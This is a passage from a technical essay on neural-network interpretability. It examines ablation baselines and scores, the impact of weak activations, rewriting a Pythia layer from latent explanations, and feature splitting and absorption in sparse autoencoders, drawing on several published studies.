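The mean squared change from a within-group swap has a factor of two because the swap removes one token's residual and adds another's. When $V$ is below one half, the swap therefore changes the activation more than mean ablation does, even though it preserves more information. A fairer baseline is a swap with any token in the text, which has a mean squared change of $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$. For the weekday neuron, the within-group swap causes 41% of the baseline's change, equal to the residual's share of the variance.

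In experiments, the effect of ablating units also depends heavily on what replaces their activations. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated randomly chosen units in the attention layers of several transformers. The language model Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of the units ablated, its accuracy was 51% when each unit was set to its most common activation, 50% when each was set to its mean, and 48% when each was set to zero. When the replacement activations came from random inputs, accuracy fell to between 18% and 27%, depending on the kind of input.

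Those inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. The researchers didn't match them to any explanation, so the experiment doesn't test causal scrubbing. But it shows that researchers can't compare damage across studies that used different replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also describes a lack of consensus on which replacement value to use, and proposes the constant that minimizes the expected loss.

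### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues devised a score that compares the simulated value with the mean. Let $m(x)$ be the network's probabilities for the next token, $m_s(x)$ the probabilities when the simulated activations replace the neuron's own, and $m_\mu(x)$ those when its mean does. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(m_s(x),\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(m_\mu(x),\, m(x))]}$$

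where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations are a perfect substitute, and a score of 0 means that they are no better than the mean. Bad simulations can score below 0.

This score directly tests whether the residual affects the network's output. If the residual had no effect, an accurate simulation of the explained part would score close to 1, even if that part accounted for little of the variance.

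Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues mostly scored explanations by correlation rather than ablation, because ablation scores take a lot of compute and correlation was a reasonable proxy. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that most of the explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text. But these explanations also predicted activations badly, so almost all of the neuron's activity was in the residual. The scores therefore don't show whether the smaller residual of a good explanation would affect the network's output.

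Oikarinen and Weng adapted the score for image classifiers by measuring the absolute change in loss instead of the JSD. They computed it for every neuron in layer 4 of ResNet-50, using explanations from their own method and three older ones. Like CLIP-Dissect, two of the older methods, MILAN and Network Dissection, describe only a neuron's highest activations.

| Explanation method | Average correlation | Expected ablation score | Reported ablation score |
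|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations, class labels | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.074 | 0.073 |

The third column isn't from the paper. It shows the score we would expect if the change in loss were proportional to the change in activation, whether that change came from the explained part or the residual. After the best linear rescaling, the errors of a simulation with correlation $\rho$ have a standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the neuron's own. If the errors and the activations have similarly shaped distributions, the expected score is

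$$1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2} \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds for small $\rho$, and it fits the "clear quadratic relationship" that Oikarinen and Weng found between the two scores. The close agreement in the last two rows is partly luck. The formula uses the average correlation, and accounting for differences between neurons would raise the expected scores. The researchers also chose the scale of the simulated activations to maximize the ablation score. With the simpler rescaling used by Bills and colleagues, the score in the last row falls to 0.060.

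Even the best explanations in the table therefore miss most of the neuron's effect. Replacing the neuron with their predictions does 93% as much damage as replacing it with its mean. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87.

This is strong evidence for layer 4 but weaker for other layers. ResNet-50 averages each layer-4 neuron's activation over the image, multiplies it by one fixed weight for each class, and adds the result to that class's total. That calculation can't give the explained part more weight than the residual. Activations from earlier layers pass through further nonlinear steps, which could in principle filter out some of the residual.

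### Do weak activations matter?

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect on the output comes from the strongly activating inputs that explainers usually see. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The impact $I(x)$ of a neuron on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. Top Impact is the share of all impact that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

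$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ in top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every image had the same impact, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. Averaged over all neurons, the top 15 images (0.03%) had 0.258% of the impact, the top 10% had 31.4%, and the top half had 77.5%. The next table splits the same results into separate bands.

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of images | Share of impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
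|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| 16th to 100th | 0.17% | 1.26% | 7.4 |
| Rest of the top 2% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| Rest of the top 10% | 8% | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| Rest of the top half | 40% | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| Bottom half | 50% | 22.5% | 0.5 |

There is a reasonable case for focusing on strong activations, since each one usually has more effect. Anthropic weighted activations by size in *Towards Monosemanticity* to argue that weak ones matter less. Strong activations did have more effect in ResNet-50, where an image in the top 15 had about 19 times as much impact as one in the bottom half. Impact also became more concentrated with depth, as the top 10% of images accounted for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in layer 4.

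Weak activations are so common that their effects add up. The bottom half of the images had about 87 times as much total impact as the top 15. The explanation "days of the week" still misses much of the neuron's activation when activations are weighted by size. The neuron is half as active on months as on the weekdays that activate it strongly, but there are twice as many months, so each group accounts for 47% of the total activation. Even if the effect on the output grows with the square of the activation, months account for a third of that effect.

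The ResNet-50 experiment probably overstates the importance of weak activations, because zeroing a neuron also removes its constant level, which affects ordinary images too. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every image could have a large impact spread evenly across images, even though a constant prediction would leave no residual. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average, would remove this effect.

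Top Impact also doesn't measure the impact of the residual. The figures show how little of the neuron's effect the explainer has seen, but the explanation may also account for some of the effect it hasn't seen. For example, an explainer that sees 15 pictures of birds may write "birds", which also predicts activity on thousands of other pictures.

Sparse autoencoder latents are inactive on most tokens, so they may behave differently from these neurons. If the weekday neuron's impact were proportional to its activation, the top 1.5% of tokens would account for 47% of the impact, and the 95% with zero activation would account for none. The argument for ignoring weak activations is stronger for units that are rarely active, but it still depends on how many weak activations there are and on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know what it means when a latent is strongly active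 can ignore most weak activity, but someone who wants to account for the network's performance cannot.

### Rewriting a layer from its explanations

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether a full set of explanations could replace a layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Ablating one neuron at a time can't show this. One motivation for the test was "microscope AI", a proposal to extract knowledge from a network without deploying it.

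They first replaced the neurons in the sixth layer with a transcoder. This has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a block's output from its input. Their transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

where TopK keeps the 32 largest of 32,768 latent activations and sets the others to zero. The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is a direct linear connection from input to output that makes the approximation more accurate. They then replaced the latents' real activations with predictions:

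1. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent.
2. Llama 3 Instruct 8B read an explanation and a passage, and rated how strongly the latent should activate on the last token. The prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gave each one.
3. Paulo and Belrose converted the ratings to realistic activations by quantile normalization, described below.
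4. They kept the 32 largest predictions for each token, computed the layer's output from them, and measured the loss on the next token.

With 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions for a single layer.

Quantile normalization corrects the scale of the predictions without changing their order. For example, a prediction higher than 99.95% of Llama's predictions for a latent becomes the activation higher than 99.95% of that latent's real activations. Without this step, the predictions were far too high, and the loss was like that of a model that had barely begun training.

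With normalization, the loss about matched that of an earlier version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of its data. This was close to the loss from setting the layer's output to zero. A predictor that ignored the explanations and called every latent inactive would therefore have done almost as well. Some of the increase in loss came from the transcoder itself, since using it with its real activations already raised the loss to that of a version trained on 25% of the data. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

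Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the latents with their predicted values. When they chose the latents with the highest detection scores, the result was still close to that of setting the same share of latents to zero. Replacing randomly chosen latents did more harm than zeroing them.

### Why 99% specificity is too low

The researchers mainly blame low specificity, the share of inactive latents that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. On each token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. With a specificity of 99%, the number of false alarms is

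$$0.01 \times 32{,}736 \approx 327$$

so the simulator predicts about 330 latents to be active where there should be 32, even before counting any that it gets right. If it also finds all 32 real ones, only 9% of its positive predictions are correct. Keeping the top 32 predictions helps only if the real ones tend to have higher ratings. If the ratings don't distinguish them from the false alarms, about three of the 32 will be real.

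| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of positive predictions that are correct, if all 32 are found |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |

Paulo and Belrose observed a specificity of about 80%. If sensitivity (also called recall) were also 80%, the explanations would score a respectable 0.8 on a detection test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. The same explanations are almost useless for picking the 32 active latents out of 32,768. Larger dictionaries make the task harder. With 32 active latents out of 131,072, even 99% specificity gives about 1,310 false alarms.

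The usual simulation score does little to discourage broad explanations, because it fails the extra-labels test. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing pairs of very similar latents to the explainer, so that it has to describe how they differ.

Quantile normalization removes many false alarms, but it also removes correct predictions. An average latent is active on about one token in a thousand, so after normalization only about ten of its 10,000 predictions stay above zero, which is a small sample for learning the right scale. When the researchers matched the predictions to the latents' real activations on the test passages, the rewritten layer did better than zeroing. They expect that a larger sample would give a similar improvement without using the test data, but they lacked the resources to check.

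Normalization may also have made the explanations look worse than they are. It gives the predictions the same average and spread as the real activations. By the earlier formula for $R^2$, a simulation with correlation $\rho$ then has

$$R^2 = \rho^2 - (1-\rho)^2 = 2\rho - 1$$

which is negative whenever $\rho$ is below 0.5. With a correlation of 0.4, the normalized predictions have larger squared errors than predicting the mean every time, and for a latent this rare the mean is almost the same as zero. But moving each prediction 60% of the way towards the mean would account for 16% of the variance. The network's loss needn't follow squared error exactly, and keeping only 32 latents complicates the calculation. Even so, failing to beat zero doesn't show that the explanations contain no useful information about the layer.

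The experiment also can't separate the residual from the simulator's mistakes, since Llama may have misjudged whether a token fit a good explanation. Same-group swaps could help by giving each latent its real activation from another token that Llama rated the same. This would keep whatever information the ratings contain and would need no normalization. Comparing several simulators this way would show how much of the damage a better simulator could avoid with the same explanations.

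## What does feature splitting show about a single explanation?

Even a perfect simulator can use only the information in the explanation, and a short explanation may omit distinctions that the layer makes. Feature splitting in sparse dictionaries can reveal such distinctions. It occurs when a larger dictionary for the same layer has several narrower latents in place of a broad one. The narrower latents respond to differences that the broad latent's explanation left out, even if that explanation was accurate.

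### One latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same 512 neurons. Their most detailed example is about base64, a way of writing any computer data with letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents for base64 | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | All tokens in base64 strings |
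| 4,096 | 3 | Letters in base64; digits in base64; base64 strings that encode ordinary text |
| 16,384 | Many more | Finer distinctions |

The three latents in the middle dictionary together seem to cover the same tokens as the single latent in the smallest one. Two of them, the letter latent and the digit latent, raise the probabilities of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. This is because neighbouring digits normally form a single token, such as "89", so the token after a digit is unlikely to be another digit.

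The third latent followed no obvious rule at first. It responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, so Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that most activated each of the three latents. Only the third latent's strings contained readable text. An explanation based only on the characters would probably have been "base64 strings", missing that this latent responds to encoded text.

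Latents for common words split too. The smallest dictionary has a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest of the three has separate latents for "the" in machine learning (followed by "dataset" or "classifier"), in abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup") and in writing about gravitation ("gauge", "spacetime"). These distinctions affect the network's predictions, but a reader couldn't infer them from the description of the broad latent.

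Bricken and colleagues found that latents from one dictionary can both split and merge to form those of the next, so the latents don't form a neat family tree. They linked two latents when their activations had a cosine similarity above about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph readable. A link therefore shows that two latents are related, but not that one replaced the other.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. *Literature Review*, an online summary of their study, mentions latents for San Francisco neighbourhoods splitting into finer ones as the dictionary grew. The smallest dictionary also has a latent for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel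 and the Golden Gate Bridge, and the largest has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues don't say that the first latent split into the second, but the two differ in detail in the same way. "Popular tourist attractions" is an accurate explanation of the first latent, but a reader can't tell from it whether the layer distinguishes one attraction from another.

An explanation of the narrower latent also misses some of its activity. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming the latent after its strongest examples, because most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge.

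Not all of the extra latents in a larger dictionary make finer distinctions. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest Claude dictionary were never active, compared with 65% in the largest. The largest had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many were active in the sample.

### Why one direction loses the differences

Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives two inputs, A and B, equally often. The neurons' activations are (0.8, 0.6) on A and (0.8, −0.6) on B. Each activation vector has a squared length of $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

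A dictionary with only one latent does best if the latent points along (1, 0). Its activation is 0.8 on both inputs, so the decoder produces (0.8, 0), the average of A and B, each time. This captures 64% of the squared length and misses 36%, which comes from the difference between the inputs. The law of total variance divides a neuron's activation in a similar way.

With two latents, one can point along A and the other along B. They reproduce both inputs exactly, and still only one latent is active at a time. A third option is to use three latents, with one along (1, 0) for the common part and two along (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the difference.

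| Dictionary | Latents active on each input | Total activation | Squared length left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent along (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 36% |
| One latent for A and one for B | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Latents along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 | 1.4 | 0% |

The last two dictionaries are equally accurate, but the training formula given earlier adds a penalty of $\alpha$ times the total activation. If each latent's activation is set to minimize the resulting loss, the dictionary with one latent for A and one for B has the lowest loss at every $\alpha$ below 2. When $\alpha$ is higher, all the latents stay at zero.

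The broad latent covers both inputs because they are similar, with an angle of 74° between them. If the angle were more than 90°, a single latent would capture more of the squared length by pointing along one input and leaving the other out. This may be partly why broad latents often cover related things, such as tourist attractions, rather than arbitrary pairs.

How much a split helps also depends on how common the inputs are. If A and B together make up 1% of tokens, a second latent reduces the average squared error by $0.01 \times 0.36 = 0.0036$. If they make up 0.01%, the reduction is a hundred times smaller. A growing dictionary should therefore tend to split groups first if they are common or their members differ a lot. *Literature Review* likewise reports that a concept's frequency in the training data strongly predicted whether it had its own latent.

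Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of latents, and that smaller dictionaries cover about the same content in less detail. If so, a small dictionary is a useful summary of a layer, and its size matters less than it might seem.

### What follows for an explanation, and what doesn't

If the broad latent in the example is active only on A and B, the explanation "A or B" accounts for all its variance but doesn't show that the layer distinguishes A from B. An explanation of a latent can therefore get the highest possible score and still omit much of what the layer represents about the inputs it describes.

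The broad description is still true, because the latent in the smallest dictionary responds to base64 however many narrower latents a larger dictionary has. That latent may also be more useful, since someone who wants to know whether a text contains base64 can check it alone instead of checking at least three latents in the next larger dictionary.

Splitting also does not measure a neuron's residual. The next table applies the explanation "A or B" to each unit in the example, assuming A and B are rare and every unit is inactive on all other inputs.

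| Unit | Activation on A | Activation on B | Variance explained by "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Second neuron | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0% |
| Broad latent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Narrow latent for A | 1 | 0 | About 50% |

The broad latent leaves out 36% of the layer's squared length, but no unit in the table has 36% of its variance in the residual. One neuron has 0% of its variance there and the other has 100%. The amount a split recovers depends on the layer as a whole, so we can't use it to judge how well an explanation fits any particular neuron.

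The last row shows why explanations have to become more specific as dictionaries grow. "A or B" explained the broad latent perfectly but misses half the variance of the narrow one, which "A" alone would fully explain. Similarly, "base64" is too broad for a latent that responds only to the digits. Explainers seem to capture some of this extra detail, since the explanations that Paulo and colleagues tested scored higher for larger dictionaries.

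Higher scores for narrower latents don't mean that any one explanation covers more. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a sparse autoencoder can score well on common evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. Each explanation may then be accurate about its own part, but a reader needs all of them to learn what the layer represents about the subject.

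### A definition based on sets of inputs

These examples leave open exactly when several narrow latents count as a split version of a broad one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, offer a definition based on the set of inputs that activates each latent. If $\theta$ is the set for a broad latent and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the sets for narrower ones, the broad latent has split when

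$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The two conditions are that the narrow latents together cover the same inputs as the broad one and that they hardly overlap. Zhang and colleagues note that we would expect little overlap under a sparsity penalty, because every input in an overlap activates more than one latent.

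The base64 latents seem to meet the first condition, but their descriptions don't meet the second. A letter in a base64 string that encodes ordinary text fits both "letters in base64" and "base64 strings that encode ordinary text". If only one of the two latents is active on that letter, the other's description has an exception that nobody wrote down. Bricken and colleagues began their investigation because one of the three was unexpectedly inactive on some base64 strings. (When a narrow latent takes over cases from a broad one in the same dictionary, researchers call it absorption.)

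The definition also doesn't cover how strongly a latent is active. Three latents could divide the inputs perfectly, and each one's activation could still vary as much across inputs as the broad latent's did. Splitting in this sense can improve predictions of when a latent is active without reducing the unexplained variation in how strongly it is active.

Larger dictionaries may not divide the sets of smaller ones so neatly. Zhang and colleagues point out that separately trained dictionaries need not be nested, and they prove that some concepts cannot be captured by any finite number of ReLU latents. Each such latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several are active at once has no dents or holes. Suppose we want the region for every weekday except Wednesday, and the layer's activations for Wednesday lie in the middle of those for the other days. Any region formed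 this way that includes all the other days will also include Wednesday.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for nested sets in 36 dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used 58,104 pairs of groups in which one contains the other, such as the tokens that begin with "st" and those that begin with "s". For each group, they chose the latent with the fewest activating tokens among those active on at least 70% of the group. The narrower group's latent was nested inside the broader group's latent in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both groups had the same latent. The test used groups that people defined, and it was done within single dictionaries rather than across dictionaries of different sizes. But it suggests that we shouldn't expect a real model's latents to form the tidy hierarchy that the word "splitting" implies.

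### When is splitting unavoidable?

Two latents were enough in the earlier example because it had only two inputs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) studies features that need several dimensions, where the inputs can vary continuously.

For example, researchers found that in the language model Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve month names lie around a ring once the average for each sentence is subtracted. A broad "months" latent could capture that average, while the ring consists of the differences between months. When they moved an activation around the ring, the model's probabilities for different month names changed, so the model uses this information.

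A ring spans two dimensions. If only one latent can be active for the ring at a time, each latent has to cover the part of the ring nearest to its direction. With $N$ evenly spaced latents, the error is largest midway between two neighboring latents. A point there is at an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest latent, and its error is $\sin(\pi/N)$ times the point's distance from the origin.

| Latents | Largest error, as a share of length | As a share of squared length |
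|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 50% |
| 8 | 38% | 15% |
| 16 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 32 | 10% | 1.0% |

Halving the error takes about twice as many latents. But if two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reproduce every point exactly, with two pointing in opposite directions along each of two perpendicular axes.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. Let a feature have $d$ dimensions, let its activations have length $t$, and let at most $k$ latents be active for it at a time. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, a dictionary that keeps every error below $\varepsilon$ needs at least

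$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents for that feature alone. The constant $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and how wide a range of directions the feature fills. For a ring with one active latent, the exponent is 1. For a feature with four dimensions and one active latent it is 3, so making the error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a thousand. With two active latents the exponent falls back to 1, and with four the problem disappears, because four directions can reproduce the whole feature. (The theorem allows negative activations, which would halve the number of latents in the table.)

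The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small continuous range of directions. If each month always produced the same activations, the ring would consist of twelve points, and twelve latents would reproduce it with no error. So for months, the theorem matters only to the extent that a month's place on the ring varies with context.

The limit on active latents is also per feature, not per token. In the Claude dictionaries, up to about 300 latents were active on an average token, and two of them could represent the months. So geometry alone probably doesn't make splitting unavoidable for a feature with only two dimensions in a dictionary of this kind.

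Dalili and Mahdavi give a second reason for splitting, which applies even when enough latents can be active. The training penalty can make extra directions useful even if the dictionary can already reproduce the feature. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for each of two perpendicular axes. In their version of the training formula, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ lowers each latent's best activation by $\lambda$, so the reconstruction falls short by $\lambda$ along both axes. If we add a latent along (0.8, 0.6), a small activation on it reduces the error term at a rate of $0.8\lambda + 0.6\lambda = 1.4\lambda$ but increases the penalty at a rate of only $\lambda$. The new latent therefore lowers the loss on inputs that lie between the two axes.

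The same argument works for any direction between the axes, because the coordinates of such a direction add up to more than 1. The argument doesn't show that every training method leads to splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi assume the best possible activations for each input and say the result doesn't extend to TopK autoencoders, which don't use this penalty.

Their experiments suggest that TopK autoencoders split features anyway when the limit on active latents is tight. They generated artificial activations from features with known dimensions, trained autoencoders on them and counted how many latents made up 90% of each feature's reconstruction. When they lowered the limit from 64 to 32 active latents per input, the count rose from 32 to 647 for features with 16 dimensions but stayed near eight for features with four. The overall reconstruction also got worse, so some of the extra latents may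 reflect a poor fit rather than a useful division of the feature.

In a published dictionary for Mistral-7B, the researchers selected 77 latents for their response to month names. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activation of those 77. They also found that clusters of similar latents in this dictionary typically had about 1.7 times as many latents as dimensions needed for 80% of the cluster's variance. In a dictionary for GPT-2, the ratio was 2.2. Even unrelated directions would give a ratio of about 1.25, because 80% of the variance doesn't require all the dimensions. The evidence from Mistral is therefore fairly weak.

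Dalili and Mahdavi propose an autoencoder whose units each have several directions instead of one. In their GPT-2 version, a unit has six directions and counts as one active unit whenever any of them is in use. They chose the unit that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and tried to predict from its six numbers which member of the family the text mentioned. They were right 86% of the time, compared with 69% when they used up to six latents from the best ordinary autoencoder.

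However, explanations of these units were slightly worse at predicting when a unit was active, scoring 83% compared with 86% to 88% for ordinary latents. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a single description may have trouble covering several related values in one unit. Even a perfect description of when the unit is active would leave out what its six numbers mean, and the researchers still often rely on manual inspection to find that out. A broad unit can keep the distinctions that splitting would spread over many latents, but a short phrase still doesn't convey them.

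### From fine features back to broad ones

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, found the reverse of splitting by starting with narrow features and merging them. Their method begins with a table $A$ of neuron activations, which has one row for each neuron and one column for each token. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

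$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted group of neurons, and the method sets all but the largest weights to zero. The nonnegative table $Y$ shows how much each feature contributes to each token. To find broader features, the researchers applied the method again to the features in $Z$, allowing fewer features each time.

They tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences about units of time. The first features included individual days. Later rounds merged them into groups such as the weekend, and then into a general feature for days of the week. Some merging was inevitable because each round had fewer features than the last, and in sentences about time, the feature for Monday had few unrelated features to merge with. (The researchers also give examples from a more general dataset.)

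The neurons provide better evidence that the broad feature is real. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for all seven days shared a core group of neurons, and that each day also had neurons of its own. They gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one group at a time, and measured the change in each day's logit, the score from which the model computes a word's probability. Amplifying the core group raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons for a single day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered the logits of other days in 40 of 42 cases.

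"Days of the week" could therefore be an accurate explanation of a neuron in the core group, with a small residual, while other neurons contain the information about which day it is. Similarly, the first neuron in the two-input example has the same activation on A and B, and only the second neuron's activation differs between them. A more detailed explanation of the first neuron wouldn't help distinguish A from B, because its activation doesn't contain that information.

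Shafran and colleagues conclude that splitting reflects how networks combine groups of neurons to build specific features, and isn't necessarily a by-product of training sparse autoencoders. Their benchmarks used fewer than 500 features, while the Claude dictionaries have millions of latents. They leave open whether the method scales to thousands of features, and what finer features it would find.

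## Are the finer features real distinctions or products of the training method?

A larger dictionary might split a broad latent into narrower ones because the network distinguishes the cases, or because the training penalty is lower for narrow latents than for broad ones. In the first case, an explanation of the broad latent leaves out something true about the network, but in the second it leaves out only a peculiarity of the dictionary.

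The best evidence that feature splits reflect distinctions the network makes comes from its predictions. The separate latents for "the" in algebra and in machine learning make different words more likely to come next, and amplifying the neurons for a single weekday raised that day's logit while lowering those of most other days. However, sparse autoencoders also rearrange features in artificial data, where researchers know the true features, and this is the best evidence that the training method produces the splits.

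### Why a combined latent is cheaper

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

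As in the earlier example with inputs A and B, the training penalty favours the combined latent because it reproduces the input equally well with less total activation (about 1.4 instead of 2 if the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1). A TopK limit also favours the combined latent because it uses one of the permitted latents instead of two.

The combined latent contains no information that "blue" and "square" lack. Its explanation could still account for all of its activity, so scoring the explanation wouldn't reveal that the penalty produced the combination.

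### Words that start with S, except "short"

Something similar happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this with a spelling task in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and had it complete a similar line for a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the new word, then looked for the matching latent in published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

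The latents never identified first letters as well as the probes did. In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to respond to words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", activates instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked whether latent 1085 had taken over the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But its activation on "short" is about five times as high as latent 6510's on other words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect.

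So the network represents "short" as starting with S and uses that information. The exception exists only in the dictionary, where the narrow latent has absorbed part of the broad one's job. This is feature absorption, and the training penalty rewards it. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of inputs that have both features, $p_{10}$ the share that have only the broad one, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues show that the reconstruction can be perfect at every $\delta$, while the average total activation of the two latents is

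$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. If 20% of inputs have only the broad feature and 5% have both, full absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25.

They found the same thing in artificial data with four features. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a narrow feature appeared only together with a broad one, the broad feature's latent switched off whenever the narrow feature was present.

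Because of absorption, an explanation such as "words starting with S" fails to account for part of a latent's activity. If the latent is silent on a share $h$ of those words and equally active on all the others, the explanation accounts for only about $1-h$ of its variance (assuming the words are a small part of the text). Listing the exceptions would fix this, but every word that has its own latent may be an exception, and an explainer that reads top-activating excerpts is unlikely to find them.

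The explanation "the word 'short'" may predict the narrow latent's activation perfectly, leaving no residual, but it doesn't mention that the latent also gives the network information about the word's first letter.

Absorption can also be partial. In one of the artificial datasets, the strength of the broad feature varied slightly. Its latent had an activation of 1.00 when the feature appeared alone at normal strength, and 0.22 when the narrow feature was also present. An explanation that covers both cases would leave this difference in activation unexplained, although the dictionary created it.

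Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the broad latent does not activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later position in the prompt.

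Some splits don't cause this problem. For example, one dictionary has separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Both are easy to describe, and a reader can recover the broad category by combining them.

### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

Leask and colleagues separated new information from old by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent contributes something the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched dictionary is representing the same information twice.

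The researchers could usually predict the result from the latent's direction, so they classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the researchers compared two dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents were novel, so most of the novelty comes from the increase in size.

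Adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. The complete larger dictionary has an error 18% lower than the smaller one, so nearly half of the improvement must come from swapping the remaining latents for their finer counterparts. The finer latents therefore also contain some new information. But most individual swaps increased the error and reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that many of the finer latents mainly help to satisfy the penalty.

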